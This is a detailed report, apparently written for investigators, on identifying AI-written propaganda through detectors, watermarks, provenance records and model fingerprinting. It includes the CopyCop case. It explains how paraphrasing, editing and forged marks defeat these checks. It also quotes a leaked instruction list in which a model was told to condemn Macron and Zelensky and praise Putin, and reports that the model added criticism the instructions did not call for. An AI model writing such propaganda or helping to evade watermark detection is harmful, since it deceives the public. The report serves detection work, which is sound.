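At 10 tokens, the log-likelihood detector flagged AI text no more often than human text, so a flag was not evidence that AI wrote the text. Binoculars was about twice as likely to flag AI text as human text at 10 tokens and about 12 times as likely at 200, provided its threshold was set for that length. With a threshold set for longer passages, it flagged almost three in ten very short human texts. Janga and Zhan estimate that log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of AI text at the same false positive rate. They recommend that a detector return no verdict when a text is too short.

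A detector that works fairly well on a balanced test set can still mislabel many ordinary accounts, as Yang and Menczer found when they studied the fox8 botnet. They scored each account's tweets with a detector that OpenAI offered at the time, averaged the scores, and labelled accounts above a threshold as bots. On a test set with equal numbers of fox8 bots and humans, this gave an F1 score of 0.84. On 1,986 random Twitter accounts, the same threshold labelled 815 as bots. Yang and Menczer checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and even "thank you" and "amen" scored above the threshold. Joining all of an account's tweets into one text did not help, because most of the fox8 accounts then scored near zero.

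Newer work on social media has run into the same limit. The detector in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) did not reliably catch machine-written comments and could not score the shortest posts.

### Other languages, edited text and unfamiliar models

A classifier learns from particular languages, subjects and models, and may do worse on others. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors in eight languages, including Russian, Arabic and Chinese. It set each detector's threshold for a 1% false positive rate on the training data, then ran the detectors on material that differed from that data. The scores below are macro-F1. In the two-way test, the detector had to separate human from AI text. The three-way test added a category for human text that a model had polished, expanded or condensed.

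| Test material | Best classifier, two-way | Same classifier, three-way | Binoculars, two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 99.5% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| From a model absent from training | 99.2% | 88.1% | 59.8% |
| In a language absent from training | 95.7% | 59.2% | 60.5% |
| Of a type absent from training, such as news | 90.9% | 61.5% | 58.4% |

New models reduced detection less than new languages or new types of text did in this test, but the four generators were all general-purpose chatbots and may write alike. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) cites worse results from a 2025 test of seven detectors by Tufts and colleagues. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of AI text caught fell as low as zero on unfamiliar subjects and models. A detector's accuracy on its own test set is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a real operation, which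 may use any model and cover any subject.

Methods that rely on predictability often fail outside English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that Binoculars, one such method, caught only 15% of AI text in a multilingual test, and they used it only on English pages. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) describes a more promising method that compares how predictable a text is before and after shuffling it. Across 18 languages, this method had a false positive rate close to zero and missed about 9% of AI text.

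Translating text into English before running a detector can make false positives more likely. *CEAID* (2025) reviews a study in which researchers machine-translated human writing into English from seven languages, including Bosnian, Czech and Latvian. Detectors flagged the translations more often than text that people had written directly in English. Investigators should therefore run detectors only on the original wording, and should not use them if they have only a translation.

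Detectors can also mistake the work of people writing in a second language for AI text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recounts a 2023 test of seven detectors, one of which flagged nearly 98% of English essays by Chinese students, probably because the students used simpler and more predictable vocabulary. This bias is dangerous in investigations of foreign influence, because a detector may flag a foreigner's English whether or not the person used AI.

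Professional editing and even formatting can also change detectors' results. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers and on professionally edited versions of them. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector. The same corrections raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. In Kirichenko's tests on Russian text, removing only the emphasis marks changed a confident verdict from machine to human.

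Rewording AI text makes detectors miss much more of it. In Wu and colleagues' two-way test, paraphrasing lowered the best classifier's score from 99.5% to 63.9% and the Binoculars detector's score from 59.8% to 41.1%. A detector that always gave the same answer would have scored 33%. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a text wasn't written by AI if somebody may have reworked it.

Experienced readers may detect AI text better than most software. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that a majority vote of five such people was wrong about only one of 300 articles. They also recognised every AI article in the hardest set, where a model had tried to make its own text look human and the detector Binoculars caught only 6.7%. But the five were judging whole articles and were the best performers among the people tested, so an ordinary analyst's judgement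 about a tweet deserves much less trust.

### AI writing by ordinary people

AI text on websites was unusual in early 2023, and finding it was alone a good reason to look further. Visokay and colleagues measured how far this has changed by sampling 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They ran one detector on every page and a second on the English ones. They corrected for both detectors' errors using labelled texts and pages from before 2022, when there was little AI text. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

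Those growth rates imply a share of about 2% in February 2023. Suppose that every page of an influence operation contains AI text and that a perfect detector finds it. In February 2023 the detector would have been about 50 times as likely to flag one of the operation's pages as an ordinary page. By August 2026 this likelihood ratio would have fallen to about four.

The right comparison also depends on the kind of site. AI text was on 11.6% of pages on the web's best-connected sites, such as large platforms and institutions, and on 27.5% of pages on the least connected, which include small businesses and local organisations. A fake local news site belongs with the second group, where AI text is least surprising. Real newsrooms also use AI. Visokay and colleagues cite a study by Russell and colleagues that found signs of AI use in about 9% of 186,000 articles published by American newspapers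 in the summer of 2025, mostly in small local outlets.

Many of these uses are harmless, such as a shop owner's product page or an activist's translated appeal. Detectors also have trouble distinguishing an article written by a model from one written by a person and polished by a model, as the three-way test showed.

A positive result is more useful when it contradicts a claim by the publisher. If a site says that named reporters write all its articles themselves, or an account presents a post as an eyewitness report, AI authorship is evidence that the claim is false. A positive result can also help to date a change in how an operation works, as it did at DCWeekly. Some researchers no longer try to establish whether AI wrote the text when they look for operations. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) looks for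 coordination in Telegram and Reddit posts instead, because AI-text detectors can become less accurate across languages, models and paraphrases, and because political posts often mix generated text with human edits and genuine quotations.

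## Reading watermarks and provenance records

Some AI output carries a watermark, which the provider adds so that a detector can find it later. Files can also carry a provenance record, which is signed data about how they were made and edited. Both have become much more common since August 2026, when EU law began to require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. A watermark is usually better evidence than a high score from a statistical detector, because it points to a particular provider and the chance of a coincidental match is often known. Failing to find a watermark proves very little about whether AI produced the content.

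### Counting green tokens

The "green list" watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the easiest to follow. A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, turning the scores into probabilities and drawing one token at random. The watermark changes the scores just before each draw, in steps that *BiMark* (2025) and *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) both describe:

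1. A program combines a secret key with the token or tokens that came just before, and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. The program adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token, so the model is more likely to pick one.
4. The model draws a token, and the program makes new lists for the next position.

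Readers notice nothing, because a word that is green in one place may be red in another. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. In text without the watermark, the count behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, and averages a share γ of the total. The test measures how far the actual count is above that average:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here *G* is the number of green tokens, *T* is the number of tokens tested, γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and *z* is the excess in standard deviations. A larger δ raises *z* and helps the watermark survive editing, but makes the writing worse.

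Suppose that γ is 0.5 and that an article in the Lakeside Courier has 200 tokens, of which 130 are green. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so *z* is about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 tries. Now take a post of 40 tokens, of which 26 are green. The share of green tokens is again 65%, but *z* is only about 1.9, which unmarked text reaches roughly 3 times in 100. (The exact figure is 4 in 100, because the formula is an approximation that gets rougher as texts get shorter.)

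Even the first result is weaker evidence if it comes from a mass search. A platform that tested 10 million unmarked texts at that threshold would get about 110 false alarms. Cutting that to about one would require a *z* of 5.2, which a text with 65% green tokens reaches only at about 300 tokens. Few social media posts are that long. An investigator can pool the posts of an account that is already under suspicion, and five posts like the one above would together score as high as the article. Pooling works only if the same model wrote all the posts and they don't repeat each other, because a repeated phrase produces the same green tokens and adds no new evidence.

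### How SynthID-Text differs

Google's Gemini uses a different method, SynthID-Text, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). It picks each token through a knockout tournament among candidates drawn from the model's own probabilities. The key and the four preceding tokens determine several scoring functions, each of which gives every token a 0 or a 1. A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates, which can include the same token more than once. In each first-round pair, the candidate with the higher score under the first function advances, with ties settled at random. The second function decides the second round, and the third decides the final, whose winner becomes the next token. The paper's experiments generally used 30 rounds.

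The tournament includes only tokens that the model could have produced without the watermark. With two candidates per match, each token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible random seeds, whereas a green list raises some tokens above their original probability. Google compared user ratings for about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down differed by 0.02% or less, which was not statistically significant.

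To read the mark, a detector with the key works out the scores of the tokens in a text and averages them. *TextSeal* (2026) turns the total into a *z* value:

z = (S − Nμ₀) / (σ₀√N)

where *S* is the sum of *N* scores, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of a score in unmarked text. If unmarked text gets 0 and 1 equally often, this is the green-list formula with γ = 0.5. SynthID-Text can also use a trained classifier to read the scores. *TextSeal* avoids it, and points out that a false positive in a legal setting can amount to a wrongful accusation.

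How strong the mark is depends on how much choice the model had. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the chance that the winner of a single-round tournament has a score of 1:

probability = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4

where *C* is the chance that two draws from the model produce the same token. If two words are equally likely, *C* is 0.5 and the probability is 62.5%. If the model is certain of the next word, *C* is 1 and the probability is 50%, exactly as in unmarked text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work. After "Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so there is nothing to mark. For the same reason, computer code and factual writing carry weaker marks than essays.

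OpenAI has its own method, called textGrain. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false positive rate of 1%. It did substantially worse on mathematics. For the 200-token psychology passages, the likelihood ratio is about 80, which is too low for searching a whole platform.

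### Images, audio and video

An image has far more room for a hidden signal than a post does. SynthID's image version changes the pixels in small ways that people can't see, and a trained program looks for those changes. Some image marks also carry a payload, a string of bits that the program tries to read back. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes one way to test for a mark by counting how many payload bits match the expected string. An unmarked image should match about half by chance, so the arithmetic is the same as for green tokens. If a payload had 100 bits and 75 matched, *z* would be 5.

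*SynthID-Image* evaluated detectors on 10,000 photographic images under 30 common transformations, with each detector's threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%. That is a tenth of the rate OpenAI set for text.

Audio marks are inaudible signals in the sound itself. OpenAI warns that its detector may miss one if the clip is very short or significantly altered. A video can carry marks in both its images and its sound. If an investigator finds a mark in only one of them, the result applies only to that part, because someone may have added a synthetic voice to a real recording.

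### Signed records

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an open standard for provenance records, which companies also call Content Credentials. When a tool creates a file, it records what it did and when, adds a short code calculated from the file's contents, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature against the signing company's public certificate and recalculate the code. The codes won't match if somebody has since changed the file, and the signature will be invalid if somebody has changed the record.

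A provenance record can contain much more information than a watermark. A sample result in OpenAI's developer documentation lists the issuer as "OpenAI OpCo, LLC", the model as gpt-image and the creation time as 18:34:12 UTC on 27 July 2026. If an account had posted such an image as a photograph of a protest on 20 July, the record would contradict that claim. Camera makers and news organisations also use C2PA, so the presence of a record alone is not a sign of AI, and investigators have to read what it contains.

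A C2PA record is attached to the file and easily gets separated from it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes. An investigator should look for the earliest copy of an image, since later ones may have lost the record. A watermark in the pixels is more likely to survive, which is why OpenAI puts both a record and a watermark on its images. The two checks can conflict, as in the sample result, where the C2PA record is valid but the SynthID check finds nothing.

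### Who marks what, and who holds the keys

The three companies whose models appear most often in this field use overlapping schemes.

| Company | Text | Other content |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text in Gemini | SynthID in most images, audio and video |
| OpenAI | textGrain, announced in October 2026 for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; optional for API customers worldwide | C2PA and SynthID in images; SynthID in audio |
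| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text, worldwide | C2PA in supported files |

Information Age reports that Google uses SynthID widely, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Meta also attaches C2PA records to media. The newsletter writer mvidmar adds that Adobe uses C2PA in Firefly and Photoshop, that Microsoft uses it in Designer and Paint, and that Meta has developed its own watermarks for images (Stable Signature) and audio (AudioSeal). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks, many of them released before the EU's deadline.

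Anthropic and Google both use SynthID-Text but with different keys, so Anthropic's detector can't find Google's mark. An investigator therefore has to test a text with each provider separately, and every extra test adds a chance of a false match. With five detectors that each have a false positive rate of 1%, an unmarked text has about a 5% chance of triggering at least one.

Outsiders can check files more easily than text. OpenAI has a public web page for checking images, audio and PDFs, and Anthropic has a free checker for C2PA records on files from Claude. Access to text detectors is restricted. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and some other organisations. OpenAI approves researchers and expert organisations case by case, because it fears missed watermarks and false positives. The Next Web (2026) noted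 in mid-August that Anthropic had published no error rates for its detector, which makes it hard to judge how reliable a positive result is. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) reported on 2 December that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed an early text watermark in 2022, was "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

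Without the key, it is hard even to tell whether a model has a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to do this for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. The test asks a model to copy a sentence containing a run of digits and then choose one of four words, such as fruit names. A watermark favors different words depending on the preceding tokens, so changing the digits should shift the choice in a consistent way. A published version of the test found no watermark in any of ten configurations. Desyatirikov then redesigned it and found a shift of 0.57 in Fable, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 in two Claude models that were presumably unmarked at the time.

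This apparent detection was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others. An unmarked Qwen model also showed a shift of 0.59 in a similar test. Anthropic later added watermarks to the two comparison models, and one of them then showed a shift as large as Fable's without any refusals. A watermark is therefore the most likely explanation for Fable's shift, but the evidence for this came only after Anthropic changed the comparison models.

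### Marking laws in the EU, California and China

Liu and colleagues note that China, the EU and the United States (through a Californian law) all have mandatory labelling rules. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The marking has to be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible. Tools that make standard edits without substantially changing the content are exempt. So are systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crimes, which means police may lawfully use AI whose output has no mark.

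Companies that sign a voluntary Code of Practice, finished in June 2026, must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. The Code allows companies to restrict access to text detectors only until reliable ones become established, and requires watermark detection to be interoperable by 2 February 2027. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the part on marking.

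According to the European Commission, those who publish AI content have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A fake news site is unlikely to comply, but failing to disclose can be illegal even if its stories are true.

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, took effect in the same week of August 2026, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes. It covers images, video and audio, but not text, from providers with more than a million monthly users. These providers must embed a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible, and offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment requires large platforms to show users the provenance data they find in files, starting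 on 1 January 2027.

China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025. Providers must put a hidden label in the metadata of generated files and add a visible or audible label to many kinds of content. Platforms must check the metadata and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated.

### When a mark gets lost

Ordinary editing weakens a text watermark faster than one might expect, because changing one token also disturbs the lists or scores for the tokens after it. Delbianco and colleagues calculate the share of the signal that survives if somebody replaces each token independently with probability *e*:

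surviving share = (1 − e)^(h + 1)

where *h* is the number of preceding tokens that the watermark uses. With *h* = 4, as in the SynthID-Text experiments, replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 59% of the signal, and replacing 25% leaves 24%. The length of text needed for the same confidence grows with the inverse square of that share. It is therefore nearly 3 times as long in the first case and about 18 times as long in the second. OpenAI's own tests of textGrain point the same way: detection fell to 17% after changes to a quarter of the words.

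Independent tests of rewording give worse results. WaterPark, a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues, tested ten watermarks on three language models. The SynthID-Text detector flagged 99.8% of unaltered watermarked text but only 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. After ChatGPT reworded the text once, the detection rate was below 30% for every method.

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, found problems even when the text had not been reworded. They tested open-source versions of three methods: the green-list method, SynthID-Text, and Unigram, which uses one fixed green list for the whole text.

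| | Green list | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts detected | 9 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Reworded versions of those texts no longer detected | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Reworded human texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |

The rewordings came from only nine, five and six original texts, so the second row is less conclusive than its totals suggest. The SynthID-Text detector also had an "uncertain" category, where it put 80% of the untouched marked texts. Google's own system may perform better, but the detector tested here had a false positive rate of 5.4%, which is too high for accusing anyone. Tamim and Khan concluded that none of the three configurations met the standard American courts apply to scientific evidence. SynthID-Text's detection rate on untouched text was 99.8% in WaterPark and 20% in this test, so a detection rate measured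 in one set-up can't be assumed to hold in another.

### When there was never a mark

Many AI-generated texts never had a watermark. Green lists and SynthID-Text work in the software that samples each token, so whoever runs an open-weight model controls whether it adds a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on such models is difficult. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, which develops Qwen, is on the Commission's list of signatories to the Code. When a model adds no watermark, an investigator has to rely on characteristic patterns in its writing.

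Text from hosted models may also lack a detectable watermark. OpenAI does not watermark ChatGPT text outside the EU by default, and six of the older Claude models on Anthropic's list may not mark their text reliably under some settings. Most posts are shorter than the Code's 200-token threshold. Operations before the summer of 2026 also predate most text watermarks, apart from Gemini's.

Adoption was poor before the EU's deadline. An analysis of 50 widely used AI systems, cited by mvidmar, found that only 38% had adequate watermarking and 8% had specific labels for deepfakes. These figures cover the tools that make content, but a platform can also remove the record during an upload or not display it. The absence of an "AI" label on a post is therefore even weaker evidence that it isn't AI-generated than the absence of a mark in the file.

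A negative result is weak evidence against AI authorship. Suppose that half of all AI text in some language carries a given provider's mark, and that the detector catches 80% of marked text with a false positive rate of 1%. The detector would find no mark in about 60% of AI text and 99% of human text, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. For a short post or a translated text, the ratio would be closer to 1 and the result would mean almost nothing.

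### Forged marks and innocent users

A high *z* value rules out coincidence but not forgery. Dathathri and colleagues list "spoofing", imitating a watermark without the key, among the weaknesses of methods like theirs. Tamim and Khan cite a 2025 study by Yi and colleagues that demonstrated spoofing against all three methods they tested. An operator could use a forged mark to make a company appear responsible for propaganda that its model never wrote. The detector's false positive rate gives no protection against this, because a forged text does fit the key.

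A watermark can also point to the wrong provider by accident. If a developer trains a model on watermarked text from another company's model, the new model may reproduce traces of the watermark. The original provider can help settle such doubts by searching its records for the text. A word-for-word match is very strong evidence that the text came from its model. The lack of a match is weaker evidence of forgery, because the provider may have deleted the record or the user may have edited the text.

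Forging a C2PA record is harder, since it requires a private key that the verifier trusts. But a valid record may show only that a file passed through a company's tool. OpenAI says its public checker looks for signs that OpenAI's tools "processed" a file. Someone could use an AI editor to adjust a real photograph of an atrocity, and a government could then cite the mark to dismiss the picture as fake. The investigator needs to find out what the tool changed, ideally by comparing the file with the original.

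The same problem affects people who use AI for ordinary writing tasks. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own text could end up with a watermarked document. A translation carries the mark at full strength because Claude chooses every word, whereas a light proofread may leave too little to detect. A refugee's testimony that Claude has translated into English could therefore carry as strong a mark as a story Claude invented.

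Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's text watermark contains information about the user. If Anthropic's detector finds a mark in the Lakeside Courier's article, that is evidence that Claude wrote, translated or heavily edited the text. It is no evidence of which customer requested the text or whether that customer published it. Only Anthropic's account records could connect the article to a customer.

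## Working out which model produced published content

Most published text has no watermark that an outside investigator can read, and only the provider can search its logs. Anyone else trying to identify the model has to rely on patterns in its writing, such as the words it uses unusually often, its usual opening lines and the way it lays out lists. Liu and colleagues call such a pattern a fingerprint because it comes from the model itself and was not added deliberately. Some of the methods they survey examine a model's parameters, and others ask the model specially chosen questions and compare its answers. An investigator who has only a published article can do neither, and has to compare the article with samples from models that might have written it.

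### Learning each model's habits

The investigator gives the same prompts to every model on a list, called the candidate set, and trains a classifier on the features that distinguish one model's answers from another's. The classifier then scores the unknown text and picks the candidate whose answers the text most resembles.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tried this on five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each, trained a classifier on 10,000 per chatbot and tested it on the rest. It picked the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. To find out which writing habits made the chatbots identifiable, they trained and tested classifiers on altered versions of the answers.

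| What the classifier had to work with | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as bold text and headings | 73.1% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| Chinese translations | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Word choice matters most. A much simpler program that only counted words and pairs of words was right 85.5% of the time. ChatGPT tended to use "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". An investigator can show a reader such phrases more easily than a neural network's score. But these habits come from chat answers, and "certainly" is less likely to appear in a news article. The five companies have also released newer models since, so an investigator would have to collect fresh samples.

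The results for paraphrases and translations would be worse in an investigation, because Sun and colleagues trained each of those classifiers on text that had been rewritten by the same model and in the same way as the test text. An investigator seldom knows whether or how a text was changed before it was published.

The method handles unfamiliar prompts better. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on four small open-weight models' answers to one collection of prompts, then tested them on answers to other collections. Accuracy ranged from 88.3% to 99.1%.

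Closely related models are much harder to tell apart. When choosing among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier was right only 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. With only the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions, it was right 63.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A text may therefore contain enough evidence to identify a model's family but not its version.

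Even the apparent model family can be misleading if somebody has trained the model further. When Sun and colleagues trained two unrelated models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy of telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could distinguish the two copies 98.9% of the time. A fingerprint can therefore come from the training text rather than the underlying model. This is a serious problem with open-weight models, which anyone can retrain.

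### When the true model is not on the list

A classifier of this kind always picks one of its candidates, even if none of them wrote the text. It typically gives each candidate a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share for candidate *i* = e^(*s*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*s*ⱼ)

where *s*ᵢ is the score of candidate *i* and the sum covers all the candidates. Suppose that an article in the Lakeside Courier scores 1 for ChatGPT and −4 for each of four other models. ChatGPT's share is 97%. If the article had scored −5 for ChatGPT and −10 for the others, the share would still be 97%, because only the gaps between scores count. The second article may resemble none of the five, but the percentage gives no hint of that.

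Sun and colleagues tested how a classifier labels text from a model it wasn't trained on. They added a sixth model, Microsoft's Phi-4, then left out each model in turn, trained a classifier on the other five and gave it the missing model's texts. The classifier trained without Grok assigned 82.8% of Grok's texts to ChatGPT, and the one trained without DeepSeek assigned 76.0% of DeepSeek's texts to Phi-4.

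These errors all go in the same direction, so testing more articles does not help. An investigator who ran 500 Grok articles through the classifier would get about 414 "ChatGPT" verdicts, which would look like overwhelming agreement. Even if the classifier recognised every real ChatGPT text, a "ChatGPT" verdict would be only about 1.2 times as likely for a ChatGPT text as for a Grok text, and a likelihood ratio that low is almost no evidence.

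In practice, there can be thousands of candidate models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories of open-weight models that people had modified to weaken their safety training. No investigator can sample them all, though many probably produce text much like that of the models they came from. A careful investigator therefore lists the candidates, includes a "none of these" option, and reports how the classifier handles text from models it was not trained on.

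### The CopyCop articles

Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, tried to identify the model used in a real operation. They collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites belonging to CopyCop, the Russian network whose early sites resembled DCWeekly. The articles date from December 2024 to December 2025 and average about 250 tokens. The sites were already going offline, so the collection contains only the articles that were still reachable. For comparison, Icard and colleagues used 2,385 articles on similar subjects that journalists wrote for the Ouest-France newspaper group.

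Icard and colleagues had an open-weight Qwen model search the CopyCop articles for leaked instructions and similar traces. It flagged 238 articles, about 9% of the total, on 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 of them, the writing model had commented on its task, for example by noting that the original article did not mention President Macron. In another 81, mostly on one site, it had adopted a role, such as an expert with over 30 years of experience. The remaining 42 contained stray English, which is weaker evidence because one example, an invitation to get new posts by email, could just as well come from a website template. They did not check the flags against human judgements, so the counts are approximate.

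One article, about Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell, opened with a checklist in which the model reported how it had followed ten instructions:

1. Extract the article.
2. Rewrite it in French.
3. Make it different but keep its essence and characters.
4. Do not mention other media.
5. Condemn Macron.
6. Condemn Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.
7. Condemn Ukraine's military leadership.
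8. Focus on France's economic problems, if the article mentions them.
9. Write positively about Vladimir Putin.
10. Do not write about people whom the original does not mention.

The model's output included a note that the eighth instruction did not apply because the original had nothing on the French economy, but that the model had subtly included some economic criticism anyway. The checklist is the model's account of its instructions, and the operator may have worded them differently, but it still shows what somebody asked the model to do.

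The rest of the collection fits the checklist. On average, 11% of the sentences in a CopyCop article contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the Ouest-France articles, as one would expect if the model had been instructed to leave out other media. The CopyCop articles were also more negative, increasingly so towards the end. But propaganda written by people would probably differ from a mainstream newspaper in the same ways, so these differences are modest support.

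Repeated text is better evidence of a common production process. After removing exact duplicates, Icard and colleagues found that nearly 10% of the CopyCop articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the Ouest-France articles. But people can also recycle text, and neither the repetition nor the leaked instructions identify the model.

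### Why Recorded Future suspected Llama 3

VIGINUM, the French agency, had concluded that CopyCop used generative AI to reword press articles, but did not say which model. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security company Recorded Future concluded that the operators were very likely running "uncensored" language models on their own servers. It identified two modified versions of Meta's Llama 3, Dolphin and Lexi, as likely candidates.

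Very little of this came from the style of the articles. The evidence was:

- In an article from February 2025, the model stated that its knowledge ended in January 2023.
- John Mark Dougan, whom Recorded Future considers the sites' likely operator, had spoken publicly of using an uncensored version of Llama.
- French television footage of Dougan showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines.
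- A web address linked to Dougan had hosted a login page for Open WebUI, software that people use to chat with such models.
- Dolphin and Lexi were the most popular uncensored versions of the Llama model that Recorded Future had in mind.

The script and the login page are good evidence that Dougan ran models himself, but many models work with Ollama. Only his own statement points directly to Llama, and he may have been wrong, boasting or describing an experiment. The date fits only loosely, since Recorded Future gives March 2023 as the Llama model's knowledge cutoff and notes that the cutoff dates models give can be inexact. A model's popularity is a reason to test it first, but it is weak evidence that an operation used it.

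Recorded Future describes Dolphin and Lexi as variants of Llama 3.1, but Icard and colleagues describe them as variants of the earlier Llama 3. Dougan had also said that he asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to train Western models further. If he did train the operation's model on them, it may no longer write like any version that an investigator can download.

### The rewriting test

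Icard and colleagues tested the suspicion with RAIDAR, a method that Mao and colleagues published in 2024. It assumes that a model rewriting a text will change it less if AI wrote it than if a person did, because AI text already contains the kind of wording that the model tends to produce. The investigator needs only the text and a model to rewrite it.

For every article in both collections, they asked seven models to produce seven rewrites each, with French prompts such as "Polish this text" and "Make this text more fluent". They then measured how similar each rewrite was to the original:

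similarity = 1 − lev(*t*₁, *t*₂) / max(|*t*₁|, |*t*₂|)

Here *t*₁ is the original, *t*₂ is the rewrite, and |*t*₁| and |*t*₂| are their lengths. Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the same count of letter changes that D3lta uses. If an article has 1,500 characters, its rewrite is the same length or shorter, and 300 changes turn one into the other, the similarity is 0.8. Identical texts score 1. The whole test used nearly 250,000 rewrites and about 670 hours of computing on powerful graphics processors.

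If a suspected model wrote the CopyCop articles, it should change them less than it changes the Ouest-France articles. Icard and colleagues tested Dolphin and Lexi, the two models Recorded Future had named, and the standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they treated as a suspect too. They also tested four models that nobody suspected.

| Rewriting model | Family | Suspected? | Changed the CopyCop articles less? |
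|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Dolphin | Llama 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Lexi | Llama 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral | No | Yes, by the widest margin |
| Zephyr-7B | Mistral | No | Yes |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Qwen | No | No significant difference |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma | No | No, it changed them more |

Icard and colleagues concluded that the test supports the hypothesis that a Llama 3 model was used and suggests that Mistral models may have been involved too. The evidence for Llama 3 is weaker than it sounds. All three suspected models passed, but they are closely related and probably edit alike, so their results amount to little more than one success. Mistral, included as a control, also fitted better than any of them.

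A more basic problem with using this method for attribution is that Mao and colleagues designed it to separate AI text from human text, on the assumption that models change AI text less, whichever model wrote it. If that is true, Llama should change the CopyCop articles less than the Ouest-France ones even if another model wrote the CopyCop articles. The Llama result would then be evidence that AI wrote the CopyCop articles, which the leaked instructions had already shown for many of them.

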